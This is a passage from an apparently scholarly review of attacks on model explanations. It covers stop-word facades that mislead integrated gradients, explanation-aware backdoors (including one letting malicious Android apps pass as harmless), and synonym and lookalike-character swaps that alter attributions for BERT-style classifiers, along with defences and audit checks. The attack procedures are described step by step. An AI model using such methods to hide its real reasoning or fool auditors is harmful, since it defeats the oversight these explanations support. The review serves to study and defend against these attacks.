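When applied to the first-word facade alone, integrated gradients gave the first word 98% of the attribution on film reviews. That figure is a share of a total that can be tiny, which would explain why the facade's attributions had so little effect once the real model's scores were added.

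An attack can succeed despite completeness, which fixes only the sum of the scores. For example, a facade could give one stop word a score of 5 and another a score of −5. That sum also depends on the facade's output at the all-zero baseline. The facade is trained to give equal outputs only on real texts, so its outputs at the baseline may be unequal.

The approximation that software uses can also fail. With 10 evenly spaced steps in the two-word example, every step lands at the same point of the ripple, where the slope is 6.28, so the software would give the second word 6.28 instead of 0. The same happens with 20, 50 or 100 steps, though 300 steps give the right answer. The completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend would reveal the error, since the scores add up to 9.28 while the output changes by only 3. Wang and colleagues used 10 steps and found that other numbers of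 steps made little difference, so their facade probably did not work this way.

They moved integrated gradients further by retraining the real model before merging, for one pass through the data, with a penalty on the size of its gradients. On film reviews, integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases and a stop word highest in 46.7%, with accuracies of 92.4% and 92.7%. A likely reason is that the real model's scores shrank, so what remained of the facade's scores counted for more. The same change had little effect on sentence pairs, where the figures were 5.6% and 6.2%.

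They also attacked an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a text one word at a time. The first word's average share of the integrated gradients rose from 5% to 18%, although it had the largest share less often than before. Integrated gradients was therefore the most resistant of the three methods, but the attack still affected it.

### Retraining a network instead of adding one

The idea of changing a model's weights to make gradient-based explanations misleading came from work on images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training three pre-trained image networks with a penalty on unwanted explanations. Depending on the penalty, the new explanations highlighted the edge of every picture, avoided the pixels that had mattered most, or were swapped between two kinds of object.

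For the second of these aims, with the explanation method Grad-CAM, the attack met the paper's criterion for success on 96.0% to 99.9% of 10,000 images, while accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Exchanging the explanations for elephants and fire engines was less reliable. With another explanation method, it worked on about 95% of test images for one network and on none for another.

Heo and colleagues also checked whether the manipulation had changed which pixels the network relied on. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. With the original explanation's ranking, the output fell about equally quickly for the original and manipulated networks. The manipulated explanation's ranking lowered the output more slowly than a random order did. So the network still relied on much the same pixels as before, and the new explanation was wrong.

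They attacked smoothed gradients but not integrated gradients. The false explanations looked convincing only after the model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. They took this as a sign that methods which combine gradients from many points are harder to fool. Later results on text support this for integrated gradients but not for smoothed gradients.

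In preliminary tests by Wang and colleagues, this kind of retraining noticeably reduced language models' accuracy, so they added a facade instead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, retrained text models with little loss of accuracy, but they manipulated attention weights, which describe how much a model draws on each word of a text. Attention weights are not gradients, so the result is only weak evidence about integrated gradients.

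### Backdoors that change the explanation on cue

A facade affects the explanation of every text, so an auditor might become suspicious after repeatedly seeing "the" at the top of the list. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced a less conspicuous attack, in which a model's explanations are ordinary unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. Noppel's 2026 thesis describes these explanation-aware backdoors in detail.

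The attacker makes a copy of each training image, adds the trigger to the copy and continues training with the loss

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (distance between the explanation and its target)

The target explanation for an ordinary image is the one the original model gave. For an image with the trigger, it is whatever the attacker chooses. The attacker can change only the explanation, change both the explanation and the prediction, or change only the prediction and keep the original explanation to hide the change.

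Noppel tested all three on small colour images. The original network had an accuracy of 91.9%. When the trigger changed only the explanation, accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 91.0% and 91.8%. Accuracy on images with the trigger fell to between 81.6% and 89.3%, with the largest drop for plain gradients. The attack on plain gradients was also the easiest to notice, because it considerably changed the explanations of ordinary images.

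A backdoor that keeps the original explanation can defeat a defence that relies on explanations. One such defence, Februus, cuts out the part of an image that the explanation marks as most important and fills the gap with generated content. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%. The success rate of a backdoor that kept the original explanation stayed above 99%, because the explanation did not mark the trigger as most important.

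The attack also worked outside images, on a network that detects malware in Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add without affecting how the app runs. Every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and the ten features ranked most important were almost always the harmless ones that Noppel had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the share of malware warnings that were correct fell from 66% to 57%, but a buyer who tested only the overall F1 score could miss this because it hardly changed (0.679 before and 0.672 after).

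Noppel's main experiments did not include integrated gradients or language models. The thesis mentions preliminary student work on models for computer code and on explanation methods designed for transformers such as BERT. The facade therefore remains the main evidence on whether changes to a language model's weights can mislead integrated gradients, and it dates from 2020 and was tested on models that are very small by current standards.

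### Who could use these attacks

The facade requires control of the finished model. It is useful mainly to an owner who has to hand over the weights, since an owner who runs integrated gradients in-house can falsify the scores directly. However, an auditor who has the weights may find the facade. With a backdoor, the victim may instead be the company that uses the model. The attacker could sell the company a pre-trained network, train one for it, or break in and replace its existing one.

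An auditor who doubts the gradients can check them by deleting words, much as Heo and colleagues removed pixels. If "the" has the highest score but deleting it changes nothing, while deleting "awful" reverses the prediction, the explanation is suspect. Wang and colleagues ran a related test, replacing words in order of their gradients until the prediction changed. Adding the stop-word facade increased the number of replacements needed, because the software tried the stop words first. The researchers presented this as another success for the attack, but an auditor could treat it as a warning sign.

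Running LIME as well would help because it does not use gradients. Wang and colleagues recommend combining methods that are as different as possible. An owner might respond by adding the two-faced classifier used against LIME. Wang and colleagues leave open whether one model could fool every method.

### Attempts to detect or repair altered weights

Adding random noise does not expose these attacks. When Heo and colleagues added noise to the weights of an original and a manipulated network, the accuracy of both fell in much the same way, and the false explanations persisted. Noppel added noise to the inputs of a network with a backdoor, and ordinary accuracy began to fall long before the backdoor stopped working. Smoothing the gradients weakened the backdoor slightly, but an attacker who prepared for smoothing restored its full effect.

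Using several explanation methods worked better, because a backdoor built for one often failed against another. Noppel then trained a network that fooled three methods at once, though accuracy on images with the trigger fell to about 80% when the attack was meant to leave predictions unchanged.

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) developed the only repair for manipulated explanations that Noppel found. It changes batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales their internal signals using values stored during training. The repair discards those values and rescales each new batch of images by its own mean and spread, which requires no further training.

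On the small colour images, backdoors that changed the prediction succeeded 100% of the time before the repair and between 0% and 10% of the time after it. The repair also moved most explanations much closer to those of the original network. Results were worse for plain gradients. On a set of traffic signs, one backdoor still succeeded 57% of the time after the repair. The method works best with batches of more than five images.

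A network without batch normalisation contains nothing for the repair to replace, and Kadir and colleagues found that such networks can still be attacked. BERT uses layer normalisation, which stores no averages from training, so the repair would not apply directly to the language models that Wang and colleagues altered. Noppel adds that nobody knows whether the repair would stop an attacker who expected it.

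Wang and colleagues suggest briefly retraining the suspect model or training a new model to imitate its predictions. Either might remove the facade, but they tested neither. Both would produce a different model, so if the explanation changed, an auditor could not tell whether the original explanation was misleading or the new model worked differently.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) changes the explanation instead of the model. Its method keeps only the part of a gradient that points in directions in which real data vary. Slopes in other directions can be altered without changing the predictions on real data, so two models can make the same predictions there and still have different gradients. In the two-word example, if the second word's number were the same in every real review, the method would discard its slope of 6.28. Applying the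 method to a language model would require estimating the directions in which real texts vary, and these are harder to define because words change in jumps rather than gradually.

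## Word swaps that change explanations of text classifiers

Someone who cannot alter a model's weights may still be able to change its explanations by changing its input text. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if another input that looks the same to a person and gets the same label can have a substantially different explanation.

Readers can see any change to a letter or word, unlike a slight change to a pixel. Attackers who swap in near-synonyms therefore rely on automated checks to keep the meaning roughly the same. The strength of their evidence depends on how good those checks are.

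The word-swap attacks are designed only to make the new explanation as different as possible from the old one, so they would be of limited use to someone who wanted to direct a reader's attention to a particular word. One of the image attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, by contrast, raises the scores of a region the attacker chooses.

### How ExplainFooler chooses its swaps

Sinha and colleagues based their attack, ExplainFooler, on an earlier one called TextFooler, which swaps words to change a classifier's label. ExplainFooler keeps the label and changes the explanation:

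1. Remove each word in turn and measure how much the prediction changes. Rank the words by the size of this change.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Discard neighbours that are too distant or are a different part of speech. Leave stop words alone, and do not change the same word twice. Discard any sentence whose overall embedding has moved too far from the original's.
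4. Discard any sentence that gets a different label.
5. Compute the explanation of each remaining sentence, and keep the sentence whose explanation differs most from the original.
6. Repeat with the next word, and stop once half of the words have changed.

Sinha and colleagues chose the limit of one half because they found that sentences start to lose their meaning beyond it.

They tried two scores for the difference in step 5. One is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of word scores. The other is the change in the explanation's "location", which they define as

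location = Σ t · sₜ / Σ sₜ

where sₜ is the score of the word at position t, counting from 0. If four words score 0, 1, 3 and 0, the location is 7/4 = 1.75. If the two middle scores trade places, it becomes 5/4 = 1.25, a change of 0.5.

The location can miss large changes. For example, it stays the same when all the credit moves from the middle word of a three-word text to the two outer words in equal shares. It can also fall far outside the text when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Two words with scores of 1 and −0.9 have a location of −9. These flaws may explain why searching with the location usually worked less well than searching with the distance.

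In one published example, the attack changes the review "a sometimes tedious film" in three steps to "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence that the review is negative falls from 0.98 to 0.57. If the software explains this probability with integrated gradients and keeps the same baseline, completeness requires the scores to add up to 0.41 less than before, so the explanation has to change even though the label stays negative.

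Falling confidence cannot account for all the results. After four swaps, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an average confidence of 0.82 on film reviews, while RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, stayed at 0.98. Yet the explanations for both models' predictions changed by similar amounts when the attack swapped only a few words.

### How much random swaps change

Sinha and colleagues also ran a version that picks at random from the permitted swaps, without using the explanations. The table gives average rank correlations between the old and new explanations when fewer than 10% of the words had changed. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. The last column divides the correlation's drop from 1 under random choice by its drop under the distance score.

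| Data, model and explanation method | Distance score | Location score | Random choice | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT, integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 57% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa, integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 53% |
| SST-2, adversarially trained BERT, integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 57% |
| SST-2, DistilBERT, LIME | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 58% |
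| SST-2, RoBERTa, LIME | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 59% |
| SST-2, adversarially trained BERT, LIME | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 65% |
| AG News, DistilBERT, integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 74% |
| AG News, RoBERTa, integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 67% |
| AG News, adversarially trained BERT, integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 60% |

In every row, random swaps, which aren't chosen to change the explanation, account for more than half of the drop. According to the paper's abstract, correlation falls by over 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change, but in the first row random swaps alone lower it by 20%. The attack lowers it by a further 0.15 with the distance score and by only 0.02 with the location score. For LIME, some of the drop may not come from the swaps, because its explanations vary between runs on the same text.

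These figures describe only the longer texts, because changing one word in a ten-word sentence already changes 10% of it. When more words are changed, the gap between the attack and random choice sometimes disappears. With 40% to 50% of the words in SST-2 sentences changed, LIME's explanations of RoBERTa had a correlation of 0.55 under both versions of the attack and 0.54 under random choice.

A reader who looks only at the most important words would notice less change on film reviews. With DistilBERT and integrated gradients, the top-scoring half of the words in the old and new explanations overlapped by 77% after the attack and 81% after random swaps. Two unrelated explanations would overlap by about 50%. The attack had the clearest effect on AG News with the adversarially trained BERT, where the overlap was 48% after the attack and 79% after random swaps.

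Sinha and colleagues trained this BERT on texts that TextFooler had altered, so that its labels would be harder to change. They expected to learn from it whether a more robust model has more robust explanations. Under integrated gradients, its explanations were less stable than those of the other two models. However, they did not report results for an ordinary BERT, so the cause could be the training or some other difference between BERT and those models.

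### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced a similar attack called TextExplanationFooler. Where ExplainFooler starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, this attack starts with the words that matter most to the explanation:

1. Replace each word's embedding with zeros in turn, and measure how much the explanation changes. Rank the words by the size of this change.
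2. Take the highest-ranked word that is not a stop word and look up 15 synonyms in the same kind of embeddings. Discard stop words and any synonym that is a different part of speech.
3. Try each synonym, and discard it if the label changes. Keep the one that changes the explanation most, provided that it beats the best result so far.
4. Continue down the ranking until the share of replaced words reaches a limit of up to 40%.

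The score to maximise is

1 − (r + 1)/2

where r is the Pearson correlation between the two explanations. It is 0 for explanations that match perfectly, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so results for the two attacks are not directly comparable. Suppose three words score 5, 1 and 1.1, and a swap changes these scores to 5, 1.1 and 1. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.5.

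Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of model on five datasets of film reviews, other reviews and news articles. Three of the models were older types of network, and three were language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). The researchers attacked explanations from plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights, but did not test LIME. The attack lowered correlations further than random swaps did in every combination they tested. With plain and integrated gradients, no kind of model was clearly more resistant than the others.

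Two partial versions of the attack show which steps matter. Choosing the words at random but picking the most damaging synonym worked almost as well as the full attack. Ranking the words but choosing the synonym at random worked only slightly better than fully random swaps. The attack's advantage over chance therefore comes mainly from trying many synonyms and keeping the most damaging one. The results also suggest that the random version of ExplainFooler, which still ranks the words, is a reasonable stand-in for fully random swaps.

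Neither attack needs the model's gradients, but both need an explanation for every text they try. To replace ten words in a 100-word text, TextExplanationFooler requires 100 explanations to rank the words and up to 150 more to choose synonyms, assuming that each of the first ten words tried has a usable synonym. ExplainFooler tries up to 50 neighbours per word, so with LIME set to 500 samples, a single word can require 25,000 model queries. Sinha and colleagues therefore cut their test of LIME on long film reviews from 500 texts to 100. A service that limits how many explanations each user can request would make both attacks harder.

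### Attacking without seeing the explanations

An attacker who cannot query the target could prepare the text using another model. Ivankay and colleagues altered texts to change the explanations from one combination of model and explanation method, then measured the effect on other combinations. With about 10% of the words replaced, some of the transferred attacks lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random swaps did. They were much weaker than attacks designed for the target.

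A second approach is to prepare the swaps in advance. Ivankay and colleagues ran the full attack on half of each test set, with all their models and explanation methods, and listed the words it replaced most often and their replacements. An attacker can then go down this list and make every swap that applies to a new text, without querying anything. On the other half of the data, these swaps changed explanations more than random swaps did.

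The full attack checks that the label stays the same, but an attacker who uses these prepared lists without querying the model cannot. The list for film reviews changes "great" to "whopping" and "bad" to "wicked", and either swap could plausibly affect whether a review seems positive.

### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

The lists also show that many of the synonyms are poor. On long film reviews, the attack replaced "movie" about 430,000 times over all its runs, most often with "cinematographic", an adjective. For news articles, the most common replacements for "Reuters", "oil" and "new" were "goldman", "tar" and "nouvelle".

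One of the paper's main examples is a news item about Romanians who want a US military base. The attack changes "rumsfeld" to "clinton", and the correlation between the original and new explanations falls to −0.07. The label "World" is still correct, but the item is now about a different politician. If a model gives different weight to the two names, the changed explanation may be accurate.

Such swaps pass the automated checks because word embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and politicians' names often do. Checking the whole sentence does not reliably catch them either. TextExplanationFooler changed the headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave". The altered article still scored 0.9 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the highest score.

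Sinha and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. When they attacked DistilBERT, perplexity rose from 131 to about 286 for film-review sentences and from 76 to about 240 for news. The altered film-review sentences also averaged about 0.6 more grammatical errors than the originals. ExplainFooler's predecessor, TextFooler, did better with human judges. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced it, reports that they found its altered texts grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. But TextFooler picks its swaps for their effect on the label, so this result may not apply to the texts that the newer attacks produce.

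Bad synonyms weaken the evidence for fragile explanations, because an explanation counts as fragile only if the two inputs look alike. They also affect the comparison with random swaps, which use the same synonyms. A careful human paraphrase might change an explanation by less than the 0.2 that random swaps typically caused.

In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that the earlier swaps were often out of context. One had turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key". Their new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, hides a word and uses a small language model to predict 15 words that would fit the gap. It changed "press" to "hit", which keeps the meaning, and the correlation fell to −0.05, compared with 0.6 for the older attack's ungrammatical swap.

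They also proposed a new measure of fragility, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the text, so a small edit counts for more than a large edit with the same effect. By this measure, explanations for most models were 30% to 50% more fragile under the new attack than under the old one when a similarity score was used to measure the change in the text. But the ratio is very sensitive to that score when the texts are nearly identical. If the similarity rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the estimated fragility doubles.

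A replacement word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. In the sports article, the new attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", with a similarity of 0.97. The article is about Ben Roethlisberger, the Pittsburgh Steelers' quarterback, so the replacement makes his own team his opponent.

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, rejected this way of choosing words for the same reason. BERT often suggested words that fit the sentence but were unrelated to the original word. They went back to synonym embeddings, although these ignore the context.

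### Misspellings, deletions and word endings

Atmakuri and colleagues compared four kinds of edit on 872 film-review sentences, using RoBERTa and integrated gradients. They counted an attack as successful if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the edit fell below a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

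| Edit | Average number of words changed | Explanations that changed substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32% |

The headline figure of 86% comes from misspelling the words that the explanation ranks highest, such as changing "astounding" to "astoumding". Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the explanation then shifts credit to other words in the sentence. An accurate explanation should show this shift if the model no longer recognises the misspelt word and relies on the rest of the review. Correcting the text with a spelling checker before it reaches the model would also remove many of these edits.

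The deletion attack removed the words with the lowest scores, which should matter least. Deleting one such word substantially changed only 7% of explanations, and Atmakuri and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is largely robust to this attack. The contrast with misspellings suggests that an edit's effect on the explanation depends largely on whether it changes a word the model uses.

They did not test random edits, so it is unclear how many of the 86% would have changed if the misspelling had been in a randomly chosen word. The count also depends on the threshold. For misspellings, about 770 of the 872 sentences had a similarity below 0.6, while 705 had a similarity below 0.5 and kept most of their meaning.

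### Changing the label and keeping the explanation

A different attack changes the label but keeps the explanation mostly unchanged, so that the wrong label looks normal. *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces individual letters with characters that look similar. It requests an explanation and changes a character in the highest-scoring word. If the label does not change, it keeps the edit and moves to the next word. It stops when the label changes or when the order of the words in the explanation has shifted too far.

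The attack typically changed about two characters. With LIME, it changed the label for 70% of film-review sentences and 75% of news articles, averaged over seven models. The new explanations usually highlighted much the same words as the old ones. Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured this with intersection over union, the number of words two explanations share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If each explanation has five important words and they share four, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. On film reviews with LIME, the overlap was above 0.70 for GPT-2 and BERT. With TextBugger, an older attack that also edits characters, it was below 0.36 for every model.

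These success rates count only changed labels, so they do not show how often the attack achieved both aims on the same text. A similar explanation can also still be accurate. If an altered letter in "great" makes a model classify a review as negative, a high score for "great" is correct. The score also points to the word the attacker changed, though a reader may not notice a lookalike character. Software could convert such characters back to ordinary letters before the model processes the text.

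A second explanation method may expose the attack. When Abdukhamidov and colleagues prepared film-review sentences to preserve LIME's explanation and then ran SHAP, the overlap fell to 0.12 for BERT and GPT-2. Texts prepared against plain gradients transferred better to LIME, with an overlap of 0.62 for BERT. Abdukhamidov and colleagues did not test integrated gradients.

### Training for steadier attributions

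Unlike a dishonest lender, an owner whose attackers are outsiders has good reason to train a model to give steadier explanations. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) tried this training on three kinds of medical text: patients' reviews of drugs, abstracts of cancer research, and hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words. They used embeddings trained on medical text to judge whether a swap kept the meaning, since general embeddings may miss distinctions that matter to a doctor.

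Ivankay and colleagues report that two kinds of training made attributions harder to change. Adversarial training uses altered texts as additional examples, while FAR training applies the adversarial approach to the attributions themselves.

One example is a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft, and the table shows the most damaging swap the attack found for each network. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean every score had reversed.

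| Training | Swap | Cosine similarity of explanations | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "happier" to "anything" | −0.32 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | "happier" to "stronger" | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| FAR | "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction" | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The first row is one of the most convincing examples of a fragile explanation in text. The altered text, "I didn't feel much better or anything", is natural English and means nearly the same as the original. The model's confidence stayed at 1.0, but many of the words that had counted for the label now counted against it. For the network trained with FAR, even replacing one side effect with another barely changed the explanation.

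That stability could also be a fault. A doctor would want to know which side effect the model had used, and an explanation that stays the same when the side effect changes may leave that out. In the extreme case, explanations that never changed would be stable but useless. This kind of training therefore needs a separate check that the explanations are accurate, such as the word-deletion test that can expose a facade.

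Adversarial training gave a different result in this example than it did with ExplainFooler, where the adversarially trained BERT had the least stable explanations. The two studies used different models, data and altered texts, so neither settles whether making labels more robust also makes explanations more robust.

Another defence builds stability into the explanation method. Ivankay and colleagues mention work by La Malfa and colleagues on explanations that are guaranteed to hold under small changes to the embeddings. But a text attacker has to use real words, and a synonym's embedding may differ from the original word's by more than the guarantee covers.

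### Generative language models

All these attacks targeted classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. AdvChar included GPT-2, which can generate text, but used it as a classifier. TransformerExplanationAttack tested models with between about 10,000 and 125 million parameters. The largest was RoBERTa-base, which Sinha and colleagues and Atmakuri and colleagues also used. Today's leading language models are far larger.

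No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to swap words in a prompt to change a model's attributions while it generates text. Sarpong and Commey covered the manipulation of explanations in July 2026, but relied on two older studies of images and one of tabular data.

Research on attribution for generative models has concentrated on new methods. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add a limited amount of noise to each word's embedding and measure how well the model withstands it. They tested six large language models on three tasks and checked whether a second model could recover the output from the highest-scoring words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences of a prompt, partly because the outputs are long. Sentence scores might be harder to change with a single synonym, but this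 is untested.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a word in a prompt by how much it raises the probability of the response:

A = log [ P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with that word left open) ]

To calculate the response's probability with the word left open, the method averages over every word that could fill the gap, weighted by how well each one fits. If the response has a probability of 0.08 with the actual word and 0.02 with the word left open, the score is log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. A negative score means the response is more likely with the word left open. The eight models tested had between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

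One of their tests shows why the definition of a fragile explanation is hard to apply to generated text. They gave a small Llama model a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. Changing the label "Passage" to "Sentence" at the start of the prompt changed the wording of the answer, but the model gave the year as 1997 both times. In classification, this would count as the same prediction. For a generative model, an attacker first has to decide whether the response must keep the same words, the same meaning or only the same key fact.

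An attacker could get around this by keeping the original response fixed and scoring how likely it is under each altered prompt, since the method of Shilpika and colleagues can score any given text. But a real user would also see the model's response to the altered prompt, and if it differed from the original, the user would have an ordinary reason to expect a different explanation.

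## LIME's sampling noise and attacks measured against it

LIME's explanation of the same text varies between runs because LIME deletes words at random, so each word's score changes slightly. An edit counts as an attack on LIME only if it changes the explanation by more than rerunning LIME on the unedited text would.

### How much LIME varies on its own

Suppose two words would score 0.30 and 0.28 if LIME could use unlimited perturbed copies of the text, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. LIME then ranks the two words in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. Using four times as many copies would halve the standard deviation and reduce this to about 8%.

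Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a tabular breast-cancer dataset, using 1,000 perturbed copies of the case and selecting five features each time. LIME selected only three features consistently, and even their order changed between runs.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le measured how much LIME's explanations vary due to sampling for text classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They generated explanations using between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbed copies of each text and compared them with explanations made from the default 5,000.

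| Texts | Average length | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 words | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Patients' descriptions of symptoms | 29 words | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 words | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Film reviews did clearly worse. With fewer than 4,000 copies, even a small change in the number of copies changed their explanations considerably. Longer texts need more copies because they give LIME more words to score, but tweets did slightly worse than the symptom descriptions, which are more than twice as long. The averages include the noisier explanations made from 1,000 copies, so they do not show how much two runs at the default setting would differ.

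Burger, Chen and Le criticize ExplainFooler's results for LIME. They argue that 500 copies are too few, which makes LIME look less stable than it is. They also object that ExplainFooler may replace the words with the highest scores. If "awful" has the highest score and an attacker changes it to "dreadful", "awful" has to disappear from the explanation.

The first criticism matters more for long texts. Burger, Chen and Le did not test 500 copies, but they report that explanations of short texts stay quite stable with far fewer copies than the default. In ExplainFooler's tests on film-review sentences, random swaps lowered correlations about as much for LIME as for integrated gradients, which has no sampling noise. The small number of copies therefore probably had little effect on the results for those sentences.

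### How XAIFooler chooses its swaps

Burger, Chen and Le designed their own attack, XAIFooler, to avoid both problems. It uses 1,500 copies for tweets, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 4,500 for film reviews, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside stop words and the words with the highest LIME scores (the top two for tweets, three for symptom descriptions and five for film reviews).
2. Delete each remaining word in turn, and rank the words by how much this changes the prediction.
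3. Take the highest-ranked word and look up near-synonyms that are the same part of speech.
4. Discard any replacement that changes the label or moves the meaning of the whole text too far. Keep the one that makes the new explanation least like the original, provided that it beats the best result so far.
5. Continue down the ranking until the number of swaps reaches a limit.

The paper gives this limit as 10% of the words in one place and 20% in another. It also allows at least three swaps in any text, which is 27% of the words in an average tweet.

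Step 4 compares explanations by rank-biased overlap. This measure checks how many words two lists share in their first place, their first two places, their first three and so on, and gives the most weight to the top of the list. For lists of d words, it equals

(1 − p) Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ sᵢ + pᵈ s_d

where sᵢ is the share of the first i words that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs from i = 1 to d. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top.

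Suppose an explanation ranks "rash" first, "joint" second and "winter" third. With p = 0.5, the shares of words in common among the top one, two and three places get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If "joint" and "winter" trade places, the shares are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the overlap is 0.875. If "rash" and "joint" trade places, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the overlap is 0.5. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases. With p = 0.9, the two overlaps would be about 0.96 and 0.90, so the difference between them depends heavily on p.

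Rank-biased overlap also works when the lists contain different words, which is useful here because a swap removes one word from the text and usually adds another.

In one example, a patient describes a skin rash that gets worse in winter, a need to moisturise regularly, and joint pain. The attack changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". "Joint" fell from third to 11th in the explanation's ranking, while the model's diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. Because that is an odd diagnosis for a rash, a doctor would have good reason to consult the explanation, and might now overlook the joint pain.

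A large fall in rank can come from a small change in score. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "headaches" has a score of 2.80 and the next five words have scores between 0.30 and 0.21. Changing "pain" to "agony" left "headaches" in first place but moved "tried" from fourth to ninth, although the score of "tried" fell only from 0.25 to 0.14.

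### How much of the effect exceeds the noise

Burger, Chen and Le compared XAIFooler with a second run of LIME on the unedited text and with random swaps. The table gives the average rank correlation for the top words, counting negative correlations as zero, and the share of top words that stayed at the top.

| Texts and model | Correlation, no edit | Random swaps | XAIFooler | Top words kept, no edit | XAIFooler |
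|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 83% | 75% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 83% | 72% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 82% | 72% |
| Symptoms, DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 88% | 73% |
| Symptoms, BERT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 85% | 74% |
| Symptoms, RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 76% | 67% |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 89% | 71% |
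| Tweets, BERT | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 87% | 71% |
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 93% | 78% |

In every row, XAIFooler changed explanations more than a second LIME run on the unedited text did. Averaged over the nine rows, the correlation is 0.71 with no edit, 0.60 after random swaps and 0.41 after the attack. Sampling noise accounts for about half of the drop from 1 to 0.41, random swaps for a further 0.11, and the attack's choice of words for the remaining 0.19. Noise accounts for about a third of the drop on tweets but between 52% and 70% on film reviews.

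They also ran versions of XAIFooler that used other measures to compare explanations. With Euclidean distance, the average correlation was 0.49. With a score based on the explanation's location, as in ExplainFooler, it was 0.73, which is no lower than for a second run of LIME. Very few swaps often moved the location a long way without changing the order of the words much.

The comparison with a second run may still overstate XAIFooler's effect. The attack requests many explanations and keeps the one least like the original, so its result can reflect lucky noise as well as effective swaps. Suppose the similarity between two runs on the same text averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 50 such values would average about 0.69, even without any edits. A fairer control would run LIME on the unedited text as often as the attack does and keep the most different result, but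 the paper describes no such test.

The swaps also made the texts less natural. Perplexity roughly doubled for film reviews and tweets and rose from 12 to between 39 and 49 for symptom descriptions. The attack was also slow, taking about seven to nine minutes per text with RoBERTa.

In a test on hateful tweets, one swap changed "think" to "thinking", which was already in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so the new score reflects the deletion of two occurrences instead of one. The higher score may therefore be accurate for the edited tweet.

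### The smallest change that is enough

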